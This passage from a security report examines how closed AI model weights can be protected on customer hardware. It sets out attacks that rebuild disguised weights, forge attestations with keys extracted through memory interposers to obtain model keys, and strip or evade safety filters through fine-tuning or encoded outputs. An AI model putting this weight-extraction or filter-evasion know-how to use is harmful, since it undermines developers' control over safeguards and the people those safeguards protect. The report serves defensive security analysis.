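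The August 2026 attack based on this observation needed no answers from the protected model and no training data. Liu and colleagues tested it on six combinations of model and task, covering image and text classification, outlining polyps in medical images, and image generation. They matched between 99.92% and 100% of the shuffled columns to their originals. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the protected ones on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 percentage points. The attack on BERT took less than 12 seconds. The rebuilt image generator matched less closely, drawing the same subjects as the protected model but with different accessories, backgrounds and outlines.

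One possible fix is to use more than one mask direction. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT and compared the extra work it creates for the secure chip with the work the chip would do if it performed all the protected multiplications itself.

| Mask directions | Rebuilt model agrees with original | Secure part's correction work, relative to doing the multiplications itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
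| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

With 512 directions, the rebuilt model was useless for a task with two possible answers, but the secure chip did as much arithmetic as it would have without the GPU.

### One formula for seven schemes

A month later, Zhou and colleagues showed that the weight disguises in seven published schemes, including NNSplitter, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak, are all special cases of one formula:

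(W + S + L) × D × Π

S changes a few scattered weights, as NNSplitter does. L is a low-rank mask, like ArrowCloak's. D scales the columns and Π shuffles them. Applying several of these disguises in any order gives another disguise of the same form, so a designer can't create a new kind by combining them more elaborately.

The whole family has the weakness that *Game of Arrows* found in part of it. Scaling and shuffling preserve each column's direction, S changes too few numbers to alter that direction much, and L affects only a few dimensions. Zhou and colleagues attacked five of the schemes and the full formula, using BERT, the image classifier ViT, and versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. Averaged over ten combinations of model and task, their copies scored about 90% against every disguise, compared with 91.1% for an attacker with the real weights and 62.5% for one with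 only the public model and the same small amount of training data.

Some schemes regularly change their scales, masks and ordering, on the theory that this makes old observations useless. Zhou and colleagues found that these changes can help the attacker, who learns something different about the same underlying weights from each new set.

Their experiments tested the disguises applied to the weights but not every other protection in the published systems. They ran each main comparison only once, and the largest model was small by current standards. The 62.5% comes from an attacker with at most 1% of the original training data. A customer with a working model on the premises can collect far more answers for distillation, so the figure isn't a limit on what someone can learn without the weights.

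The paper proposes extending the formula to blend columns together. In the worked example, adding three times (2, 4) to five times (1, 3) gives (11, 27), which points in neither original direction. The extension also blends rows. It reduced the attack's average score to 62.2%, about what an attacker could achieve without the disguised weights.

Results on individual tasks varied around that average. On one, the copy of the smaller Qwen model scored 67%, compared with 51% for an attacker without the disguised weights, so the disguise may still have leaked something useful. Zhou and colleagues also tested the extension only against the attack they had designed for the older schemes. They explicitly do not claim that it is secure, and they leave attacks aimed at the new blending to future work.

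The extension had about the same overhead as ArrowCloak, but neither was fast. In the researchers' prototype, one of BERT's 12 blocks took about 0.9 seconds to run. Much of that time was spent moving data between the GPU and the secure chip, which better engineering could reduce.

### Could a better disguise work?

These schemes have repeatedly failed because they disguise the weights with simple operations that use few secret numbers. Designers have relied on such operations because the secure chip must undo the disguise with much less arithmetic than the GPU uses. For a 768-by-768 matrix, ArrowCloak uses about 3,000 secret numbers (the ordering, scales, mask and mask amounts) to disguise 590,000 weights.

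Ordinary encryption can protect a file of any size with a 32-byte key, so a short secret is not a weakness in itself. But a GPU cannot do useful multiplication with weights encrypted that way. A disguise that works with an ordinary GPU has to preserve some of the matrix's structure. The attacks on ArrowCloak and its predecessors succeeded because the preserved structure was enough to identify the original columns.

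A disguise that needs little computation could still work. Zhou and colleagues' theorem covers only combinations of the operations in their formula, which excludes GroupCover, a 2024 scheme that mixes groups of columns more thoroughly. They suspect that an attacker could work out GroupCover's groups, because the scheme chooses them using distances between columns that a public model may reveal, but they did not test this. A designer might also find a valid security proof of the kind that ArrowCloak lacked. Without one, resisting the last published attack is weak evidence that a scheme is secure, since ArrowCloak resisted ArrowMatch but lasted only about a year.

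The August and September attacks may also be less effective against the models that developers most want to protect, because both need the public model from which the protected one was fine-tuned. When Liu and colleagues substituted an independently trained model with the same architecture as GPT-2, they matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the rebuilt classifier's accuracy fell to 52%. Attackers would have no suitable public model if a company trained its model from scratch and no version, including early ones, was published or leaked. The company would still have to avoid the masking shortcut, which Saini and colleagues broke without a public model.

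Customers and developers may have trouble telling which schemes have already failed. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey published in November, cites TransLinkGuard as an example of hardware isolation protecting a provider's model on a customer's machine. Two months earlier, Zhou and colleagues had rebuilt models from weights disguised using TransLinkGuard's method, with an average score of 90.6%.

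If the disguise were sound, copies of the file would be useless without the secure chip, and the chip could stop working when a licence expired. Software alone could not meet either requirement. But the developer would still be relying on the chip to keep its contents secret, and none of the three 2026 attacks tested whether it would.

### Securing a few whole layers

*On-Premises LLM Deployment Demands a Middle Path* (2025) proposes a "semi-open" design that keeps a few of the model's early layers entirely inside secure hardware and gives the customer the remaining layers in readable form, so it does not depend on disguised weights. A hospital could then fine-tune the open layers on its own records without sending those records to the developer.

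The main threat is that a customer could train a substitute for the missing layers and attach it to the open ones to get a complete model. Earlier work on small models had secured only the output layer, but the paper found that this did not adequately protect large language models against distillation. Securing the early layers worked much better, making the model about as hard to distil as a fully secured one. One likely reason is that errors in a substitute early layer pass through all the later layers and can grow on the way. Distillation is still possible, because a customer can distil even a fully secured model from its answers.

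The secure hardware also has to be fairly powerful. A layer of Llama-3-8B has roughly 220 million weights, so two layers would take up about 880 megabytes at two bytes per weight, which is too much for the phone chips described above. At the speed Saini and colleagues measured on their SGX server, running two layers would take about half a second per token, ten times the hospital's target. A semi-open model would therefore probably need a GPU with its own TEE for the early layers, and a customer with such a GPU might be able to secure the whole model.

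The paper presents local deployment of closed models as a way to reduce misuse, but the semi-open design leaves the safeguards open to removal. If two of 32 layers are secure, the customer can read and retrain the other 30. The design does not distinguish a hospital adapting the model to its records from someone training it to comply with harmful requests. Because it lets customers fine-tune freely, it does not meet the requirements that they be unable to remove safeguards or retrain the model without permission.

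Splitting the model would still limit the damage compared with an open-weight release. Someone who removed the refusals could publish the altered layers, but other people could use them only with access to the secured layers or a good substitute. The developer could refuse to supply the secured layers to anyone it did not trust and design the hardware to stop running them when a licence ended.

A developer could also put a filter inside the secure part. The early layers process the prompt and nearly all of the answer, because each new token is added to the input. The filter could check both and stop the model when it detected a dangerous request. But a determined customer might train the open layers to produce answers in a code that the filter did not recognise, and the developer would have no logs that could reveal this.

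## Encrypted weights that only approved hardware can unlock

A customer whose GPU has its own TEE can run the whole model inside protected hardware, so the developer does not need to disguise the weights or leave some layers open. It can encrypt the file with a standard, well-tested cipher and send it to anyone, since the file is useless without the key. The difficulty is releasing the key only to machines that will keep it secret, because the person requesting it controls the machine, its operating system and its network connection.

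### How the key reaches the machine

On current servers, a TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the real computer's operating system never holds. Intel sells this as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. With Nvidia's confidential GPUs, the protected area also includes the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a GPU that starts in a confidential mode, with encryption on its links to the processor and to other GPUs.

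The developer cannot see the customer's machine, so the chips have to supply evidence about it. As the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a measurement, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software being loaded. It then creates an attestation by signing the measurement with a secret key whose certificate traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU can also produce an attestation, using a key fused into the chip at the factory.

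NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* gives a reference design, a template for companies that want to run other people's models this way. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released an open standard for the same job called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). OPAQUE's Imran Siddique summed up its purpose to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*: "WCM protects the model from the customer." The exchange goes roughly as follows:

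1. The developer encrypts the weights and signs a policy that lists the measurements of the software it approves.
2. The customer downloads the encrypted file and starts the approved software in a confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine generates a public key, pk, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to it, and a matching private key that stays in protected memory.
3. The virtual machine asks a key broker, a server that controls the model key, to release it. The broker replies with a challenge n, a random number that it will accept only once.
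4. The processor signs a statement that ties together the measurement m, the challenge n and the public key pk. If the policy requires it, the GPU supplies signed evidence too.
5. The broker checks that the signatures come from genuine chips, that nobody has revoked the chips' certificates, that m is on the approved list and that n is the number it has just sent.
6. The broker encrypts the model key with pk and sends it. The virtual machine recovers the model key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to answer prompts.

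The challenge stops a customer from reusing a statement that the machine signed before the developer withdrew its approval. The public key stops the customer from forwarding the challenge to an approved machine and presenting that machine's statement as their own, because the broker would reply with a message that only the approved machine could read.

WCM also has the broker store in advance the identity of the policy it must apply. The developer signs that policy together with a custodian, the organisation that runs the broker. Without the stored identity, a customer could write a policy approving their own software and sign it with their own keys, and the signatures would be valid.

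OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. According to Help Net Security, however, the public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Its suite of 91 tests also uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Passing the tests shows that the code makes the right decision from its inputs, but is no evidence that a particular server can keep weights secret. Even the runs at Azure and Google Cloud took place in buildings where a customer cannot open the server.

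### What confidential mode costs

The design is far faster than the cryptographic methods, which slow a model down at least a thousandfold. NVIDIA claims that its Blackwell GPUs reach up to 98% of normal performance in confidential mode. Its own table for a Qwen model with 397 billion weights covers 14 combinations of prompt length and load. Tokens produced per second fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%, with a median loss of 3.5%, and only two of the 14 runs kept 98% or more of normal speed.

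Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, another company that sells in this field, measured losses of about 1 to 3% on Blackwell B200 GPUs with well-configured software and 30 to 40% with popular software in its standard form. They attribute the losses to slower messages to the GPU, whose arithmetic still runs at almost full speed. The processor has to send the GPU an instruction for each small piece of work, and encryption raises the time per instruction from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds.

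In a test program that needed about 181 such instructions for each step of text generation, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the researchers recorded the whole sequence in advance and sent it as a single instruction, the slowdown fell to 4%. Encrypting the links between GPUs also slows models that are spread over several of them, especially in training, which lost 10 to 13% of its speed on eight GPUs.

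Older chips seem to lose more performance, though the results conflict. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found a loss below 7% for most queries on the H100 and almost none for larger models. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses, with the larger of their two models losing more. Total output fell by 15.0% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for a Qwen model with 30 billion weights. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the gap by the slower figure.) The wait for the first token rose by 22% and 28%, respectively. Differences in software may explain much of the disagreement, given how much settings alone changed the results on the B200.

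Even the slowest of these results would be fast enough for the hospital described earlier, which wants 20 tokens a second for each request. In confidential mode, Mistral-7B produced 25 while handling ten requests a second, and the Qwen model produced 44 at five requests a second. Starting up also takes longer, but the server needs attestation only once per start. At the 10 gigabytes a second that Asad and Grunseid measured on the encrypted link to one GPU, a 246-gigabyte model would load in about 25 seconds, or less if several GPUs loaded their shares at once.

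### Keeping the safeguards in force

If attackers cannot extract the hardware's secrets, this design comes closer to meeting the six requirements than any software-only design. The model runs on the customer's premises at a useful speed, but the customer cannot read the weights, and a copied file will not open on a machine the broker has not approved.

The developer can build safeguards such as filters into the approved software, where the measurement covers them. If a customer deletes a filter, the measurement changes and the broker withholds the key. The WCM demonstration simulates this on a small scale. In Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique describes giving the broker an approved measurement and then one that represented a modified program. The broker released the placeholder key for the first and withheld it for the second.

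This also removes a conflict in OML, where the model's owner could not screen a prompt without learning something about it. Here the filter checks the prompt on the customer's own machine, so the developer need not receive it. A hospital could run discharge summaries through a filter for weapons requests without sending the records off-site.

Approved software can still leak the weights. Siddique points out that a program with a function for exporting the weights still has that function after the developer approves it. Bugs are a more likely problem. The programs that serve large models are long and change often, and a flaw that let a customer run their own code inside the virtual machine would expose everything in it. NVIDIA says its design does not cover application vulnerabilities. A customer with their own machine can look for such flaws without the developer noticing.

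Some weaknesses arise when the host computer starts the virtual machine. In 2025 researchers published BadAML, an attack in which the host puts code in the hardware description it gives the virtual machine at startup. The virtual machine then runs that code with access to its protected memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that another firm reproduced the attack on AMD servers. The essay adds that Intel's system can include the description in its measurements when properly configured. Such mistakes can be fixed, but a developer has to find them before releasing the key, because a later fix cannot bring stolen weights back.

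Fine-tuning can work on the same principle. The customer cannot train the model unless the approved software includes a training program. A developer who wants to allow fine-tuning can have that software train on the customer's private records and keep the result encrypted. The software could then test the new version on a fixed set of harmful requests and discard it if its refusals had weakened. These tests would miss some problems, as they do for fine-tuning through an API, but the filters would stay in place around the altered model. WCM's test suite includes checks on the lineage of derived models, so a policy can treat a fine-tuned version as a descendant of the original.

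The developer may also want records. In August 2026 OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, a common format for signed records of which software ran, which policies applied, what classes of data were involved and which tools an AI agent used. Such a record could show that a filter was running all month without revealing any prompts. The customer controls the network and can block the record, so the developer would have to renew access only after receiving it.

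Counting queries could slow distillation, but the broker would have to keep the count, since the customer could reset one stored on their own disk. Filters inside the machine could also look for the patterns of questions that distillers use, and the developer could revise the filters by approving a new version of the software.

### Ending access on a machine that may be offline

A developer cannot rely on sending a stop command, because the customer can unplug the network cable. WCM instead requires the protected software to renew its authorisation with the broker at a set interval. If renewal fails, for example because the customer has blocked the broker, the software must stop serving the model and wipe the key from its memory.

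The renewal interval is a compromise between ending access quickly and tolerating network failures. If the software renews every day, the developer can end access within a day, but a longer network failure will shut down a hospital's record system. If it renews every month, the hospital can keep working through almost any failure, but a customer misusing the model can continue for up to a month after the developer finds out.

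An air-gapped site cannot renew over a network. Staff could carry the challenge and the signed reply in and out on a portable drive, which would be tolerable once a month. But the key exists only in protected memory, so they would also have to repeat the exchange after every power cut or software update. The site could run its own broker, but that would put another secret in the customer's hands, and the local broker would have no record that a chip's certificate had been revoked until someone carried in the update.

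The software also needs a clock that the customer cannot stop or set back. The Agentic AI Foundation's account leaves deployment teams to find a suitable time source and to make sure that the key is actually gone from memory when the software reports wiping it. A connected machine can get the time from the broker, but offline, enforcing the licence's expiry date depends on how well the hardware clock resists tampering.

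### The customer as a physical attacker

Everything so far assumes that nobody can get secrets out of the chips. Makers of TEEs design them mainly for the cloud, where the building has guards and the threat is a hostile program or a prying administrator. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, notes that TEE makers' security claims have always excluded attacks by people who can open the server. In protected local deployment, the server's owner can open it and has the strongest motive to extract the weights.

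The weakness is in the memory. A processor keeps only a little data on the chip and stores the rest in separate memory modules, encrypting it on the way out. Current server chips do this deterministically, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Someone watching the connection cannot read the data but can recognise when a value repeats, and may be able to work out a secret from the pattern. Intel's older TEE for personal computers resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). Designers dropped this variation in server chips so that the protected memory could grow from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

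Researchers once put the cost of tapping this connection at around $170,000. In September and October 2025, two research groups published three attacks that did it for much less. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, attacked Intel's SGX on servers with DDR4 memory, an older standard. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer that observes and redirects memory addresses, and it worked against both Intel and AMD. KU Leuven says that the attack leaves no trace and requires only limited access to the server, such as a maintenance worker has.

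In *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers then extended WireTap to servers with DDR5 memory, including the TDX system used in Nvidia's speed tests. They built the equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a fourth attack, which needed no interposer. The attack used flaws in the firmware of AMD's EPYC Milan processors to extract the secret from which each chip derives its attestation keys.

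| Attack | Equipment | Products attacked | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | An attestation key, in under 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to protected memory, including the ability to change it |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | An Intel attestation key, in about 15 minutes, and other signing keys from a protected AMD machine |
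| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) | Software only | AMD EPYC Milan | The root secret behind the chip's attestation keys |

Chuang and colleagues bypassed the protections of Nvidia's GPUs without breaking into the GPUs themselves. A forged attestation for the processor let them present evidence from a confidential GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. They passed Nvidia's checks while running the AI workload with no protection.

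The manufacturers do not dispute the findings. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and it declined to issue a CVE, the standard public notice of a vulnerability. It said that an integrity feature on newer Xeon processors offers some additional protection against attacks that redirect addresses, as Battering RAM does. This feature would not obviously stop an attacker who only observes memory traffic. A month later, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) listed the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 as affected but did not change the company's position. AMD also called the attacks out of scope and planned no firmware updates, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

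Sellers of model protection have been slower to adjust. Corvex (2026) launched a product in March that protects weights with Intel TDX and Nvidia GPUs. Its co-founder called the protection "a certainty", even though Chuang and colleagues had extracted a TDX attestation key from a fully updated machine five months before the launch.

### Why one extracted key is enough

An attacker who extracts the processor's attestation key can get the weights without pulling all 246 gigabytes through a probe. In the exchange above, the broker decides whether to release the model key based on a signed statement containing m, n and pk. The attacker can write and sign that statement themselves, using the approved value of m from the policy, the broker's fresh n and their own public key. The signature is valid, so every check succeeds and the broker encrypts the model key to the attacker's public key. The attacker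 can then decrypt the weights on a machine with no protection.

OPAQUE acknowledges that a valid signature cannot show whether the signing key is still inside the chip. Updating the machine does not fix this. TEE.fail reports forging a TDX attestation with nonsensical measurements, to which Intel's verification software gave the highest trust rating.

After that, every control described in this section fails, because the attacker has the same freedom as the holder of an open-weight model. The developer can revoke the chip's certificate, which prevents further forgeries with that key but doesn't stop the attacker from using the weights. TRACE records from that machine would also be unreliable if the attacker could sign them with the stolen key.

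The risk also grows with the number of customers. As an illustration, if each site independently had a 1% chance of leaking the model while it was still valuable, the chance of at least one leak would be 63% for 100 sites and over 99% for 500. Encrypting each customer's copy with a different key does not reduce this risk, because all the copies decrypt to the same weights. A different fingerprint for each customer might help the developer trace a leak and sue, but the model would stay public.

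Extraction still takes skill, and a regulated bank has a lot to lose by breaking its contract. Researchers carried out the published attacks in laboratories, which is not evidence that anyone has stolen a commercial model this way. A developer might reasonably accept the risk for a few customers it knows well. But the equipment costs less than many laptops, so the developer could not accept the risk for anonymous buyers, or for a model whose leak would be dangerous as well as expensive.

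### Seals, inspections and location checks

Chuang and colleagues suggest two defences that need no new chips. The broker can require proof that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or it can keep a list of individual processors known to be in safe places and refuse all others. A broker that relied only on attestation could release the model to anyone who bought an affected server second-hand and extracted its key.

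Methods for verifying who controls a server and where it is are at an early stage. Intel has designed Platform Ownership Endorsement, under which a server's operator signs a statement that it controls the machine. Resetting the machine gives it a new identity and invalidates old endorsements, so an operator can recover after a suspected theft. But according to an essay from Ritual's developer, Intel had not yet shipped the tools and AMD had announced no equivalent. Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends people to verify where a machine is, which is hard to do for thousands of processors. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for machines in a similar way.

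These checks work well against outsiders but poorly against the customer. A hospital's server belongs on the list and is in the hospital, so it would pass even if the hospital wanted to steal the weights. An endorsement signed by the hospital gives the developer no new information. The hospital's guards and locks protect the server from burglars and, to some extent, from dishonest staff, but not from the hospital itself, which controls them.

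Protecting the model from the customer would require something the customer does not control. A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened the case, but only at the next inspection. With monthly inspections, an attacker who needs 15 minutes would have an average head start of about two weeks. The seal would still be useful, because the interposer may leave no other trace and the threat of a lawsuit deters companies that can be identified.

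An enclosure that detects opening and erases the model key would act sooner, but it would not be enough by itself. The attacker could still remove the processor, take as long as necessary to extract its attestation key, and then request a new copy of the model key from the broker. The enclosure would therefore have to send the broker its own signed reports, which an air-gapped machine cannot do, and the broker would have to remove the processor from its list as soon as the reports stopped. Ordinary repairs would trigger the same response, so the developer's staff, or someone the developer trusted, would have to be present whenever a memory module or fan failed.

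Another option is for a hosting company in the customer's country to keep the server under guard in a building that neither the developer nor the customer runs. The developer would approve the hosting company instead of the customer. This could satisfy a bank whose regulator requires data to stay within the country, but not a customer who needs the model on an isolated network in its own building. The local government would also remain a risk. The Ritual essay warns that a state can compel a data centre's operator to cooperate in secret, and speculates that a state with authority over the chip manufacturer might also obtain signing keys.

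A lasting fix requires new chips, because Intel cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Those processors will remain exposed for as long as people use them. CoreWeave, a cloud company, plans to offer Nvidia's third-generation confidential computing on its coming Rubin machines, covering processors, GPUs and the links between them. This wider coverage will help against hostile software. Its value against an owner with an interposer depends on whether repeated data still looks the same in encrypted memory, and whether someone watching that memory can obtain the attestation keys. More radical designs would derive the signing key from tiny variations in the silicon that probing tends to destroy, but one research programme on such designs is due to take four years. Once resistant processors exist, a developer could tell its broker to refuse all older ones, but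 its customers would then have to buy new servers.

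## Closed models already running outside their developers' data centres

Some developers already place closed models in buildings they do not own. So far they have relied on guards, contracts and careful customer selection at least as much as on protected chips.

### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which maintains nuclear weapons for the US government. Researchers from two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the machine, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025).

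Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, written after a January 2026 visit to Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes an OpenAI representative arriving there in May 2025 with armed security and the weights of a model called o3 in locked metal briefcases. The supercomputer, Venado, was on a classified network by late August, when the laboratory announced the installation (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Its planned uses included studying how plutonium ages.

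OpenAI, the laboratory and Vox describe protections that depend on the site and the people involved. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, and OpenAI said it would review uses selectively and have its own researchers with security clearances advise on safety. Neither announcement mentions encrypted weights or attestation.

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the rooms in which US agencies handle highly classified material. They tend to have thick concrete walls and armed guards, their computers are cut off from outside networks, and staff may not bring in phones, USB drives or fitness trackers. These precautions make it hard for one employee to walk out with a file, but they would not stop the institution that runs the building from taking it. OpenAI is therefore trusting the US government itself, which has little reason to publish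 the model and could prosecute anyone who did.

The Vox article, published in April 2026, mentions no model on Venado newer than o3, which was then about a year old. Installing a newer model on an isolated machine requires another delivery. Bennet (2026), in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, expects the laboratory's two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, to be fully in service in 2027 and 2028. Slow updates disadvantage the scientists, but they also mean that a thief would get a model the rest of the industry has already surpassed.

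### Classified military networks

The US Defense Department uses closed models on a larger scale. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a deal worth up to $200 million to build prototypes, which became the basis for the tools now on the department's classified networks.

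Claude was one of the few models available there at first, largely through Palantir's Maven platform, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) noted that Anthropic was missing. TechSpot also lists Oracle.

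Not all of these companies have weights to hide. Nvidia's agreement centres on its Nemotron models, which are open. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide the computers, so a closed model on these networks may run on a machine owned by a cloud company cleared for secret work, rather than by the model's developer or the military. OpenAI's deployment is cloud-only, which makes it closer to a closed API in an unusually well-guarded data centre than to a model on the customer's own machine. Much of the contract paperwork is redacted, and little is public about what protects the weights from the companies that host them.

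OpenAI can still partly observe how the military uses its model. Its account of the agreement said security-cleared engineers would work alongside the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". A developer can station staff with only a few large customers, not at every hospital that wants a local model.

A powerful customer can also ask the developer to weaken the safeguards, which encryption cannot prevent. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document calling for versions of OpenAI's models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then retracted this. The Pentagon now says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. Outsiders cannot check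 whether the version signed on 27 February 2026 contained the wording, because the section with the same heading is entirely redacted. The fourth requirement for protected local deployment, that the recipient cannot remove the safeguards, assumes that the developer wants to keep them.

Anthropic lost its place in a dispute over similar limits. It wanted the contract to rule out certain uses in mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on allowing "all lawful purposes" and labelled the company a supply chain risk. The Intercept reports that a federal judge overturned the designation in August 2026. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said a second designation, under another law, was still before an appeals court (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

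The department took a long time to stop using Anthropic's models. On 10 September, more than six months after OpenAI signed its classified contract, Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved off them and that the rest was due to move by the end of the month. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. A licence that expired on a fixed date would have given the department much less time to find a replacement.

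### Gemini on other people's servers

Google sells a product that uses the same idea, Google Distributed Cloud. It lets customers run Google's cloud software outside Google's own data centres, on anything from one server to hundreds of racks, and it can run Gemini, Google's closed flagship model. One version stays connected to Google and the other is air-gapped. Sambi (2026), a vice-president at Google, says the air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies.

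Several kinds of company can hold the machine that runs the model. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes dedicated hardware that Google manages on the customer's network. Elsewhere, Google Cloud says customers can buy suitable Nvidia Blackwell systems from Google or from their preferred supplier. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertised Dell servers for this purpose for the second half of 2025, with one licence fee per server.

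The hosting company Cirrascale began offering Gemini "on-premises" in April 2026, but it uses the term loosely. TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026) describes customers running the model within their own infrastructure "in Cirrascale data centers". A bank that chose this option would rely on Cirrascale's physical security, which may be safer than the bank's from Google's point of view.

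Much of the protection here comes from the hardware. Google advertises confidential virtual machines and Intel SGX attestation in its documentation as protection for the weights and the prompts. In an interview republished by longform.social, Cirrascale's Driggers says that the model sits in memory, never on a hard drive, and that the machine shuts down if anyone breaks in, which wipes the model. Staff can update an air-gapped system by briefly connecting it to Google over a private line. For customers who cannot allow that connection, Cirrascale replaces the whole server and purges the old one, according to *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*.

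The same article claims that even someone with physical possession of the hardware cannot extract the model. Intel and AMD do not promise that level of protection for their chips, and WireTap extracted an SGX attestation key with cheap equipment. No public report describes such an attack on a Gemini appliance, and a machine that shuts down when someone opens it is harder to tap. But a customer that bought the server from its own supplier could install the tapping equipment before Google loaded the model.

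AWS's on-premises service for Claude leaves less to the customer, because AWS runs the equipment itself.

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, lets customers run its models in their own data centres. It has also published the weights of some of them, including Command A in March 2025, under a licence that forbids commercial use. Those weights are on Hugging Face, and the only barrier to a business using them for free is legal. A company that pays for a private deployment of one of these models is therefore buying permission and support.

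### Whose secrets the hardware protects

Advertisements for private AI usually promise to protect the customer's data. Dell's title mentions data control, and Cirrascale tells customers to keep their data behind a firewall, but neither statement is about protecting the weights. A product can keep every prompt away from the developer and still store the model in an ordinary file that the customer's staff can copy.

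According to NVIDIA's account of Gemini on Blackwell chips, the hardware is meant to keep outsiders from seeing or changing the customer's prompts and fine-tuning data, and to protect the model's owner against unauthorised access and tampering. The chip works the same way for both protections, though the likely attacker differs.

When a hospital runs Gemini on a server in its own building, the same processor can protect patients' records from Google much more strongly than it protects the model's weights from the hospital. The hospital can keep Google's staff away from the server, so Google would have to get in through software, but the hospital has physical access to the machine. A certificate or test that covers only the customer's data is therefore poor evidence about how well the weights are protected.

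At Los Alamos, the isolated network keeps nuclear data from reaching OpenAI and makes it harder for anyone to send the weights out. But it does not protect OpenAI from the people who administer the network.

### Two leaks from limited distribution

Before these products existed, two developers shared weights with selected recipients and lost control of them. Meta announced its first LLaMA model in February 2023 and gave the weights to academics and other researchers case by case, under a research licence. VentureBeat reports that the model leaked to 4chan, an anonymous message board, a week after the announcement.

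Two US senators later wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the leak had happened, and said the company's vetting and safeguards appeared to have been minimal (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Stricter vetting might have delayed the leak, but Meta was giving a readable file to many people, any of whom could copy it. By the time the senators wrote, Meta was already working on a successor for commercial use.

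The second leak was of an old model that Mistral, a French developer, had trained from that successor, Llama 2. The model appeared on 4chan in January 2024 under the name Miqu-1-70B, and users noticed that it resembled Mistral's products. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had released it, Dataconomy (2024) reported. The leaked copy was watermarked, meaning it carried a hidden identifying mark, and quantised, meaning someone had rounded the weights to make the file smaller.

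The Decoder reported that the leaked model matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most early community tests. The watermark did not stop anyone from running it. Unlike Meta, whose model was leaked in an anonymous post, Mistral knew which customer was responsible, but this did not help it get the model back.

Neither leak needed a technical attack, because the recipients already had readable weights and one person was willing to share them. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public theft of weights as of December 2025, which is consistent with these leaks if theft means breaking into a developer's systems.

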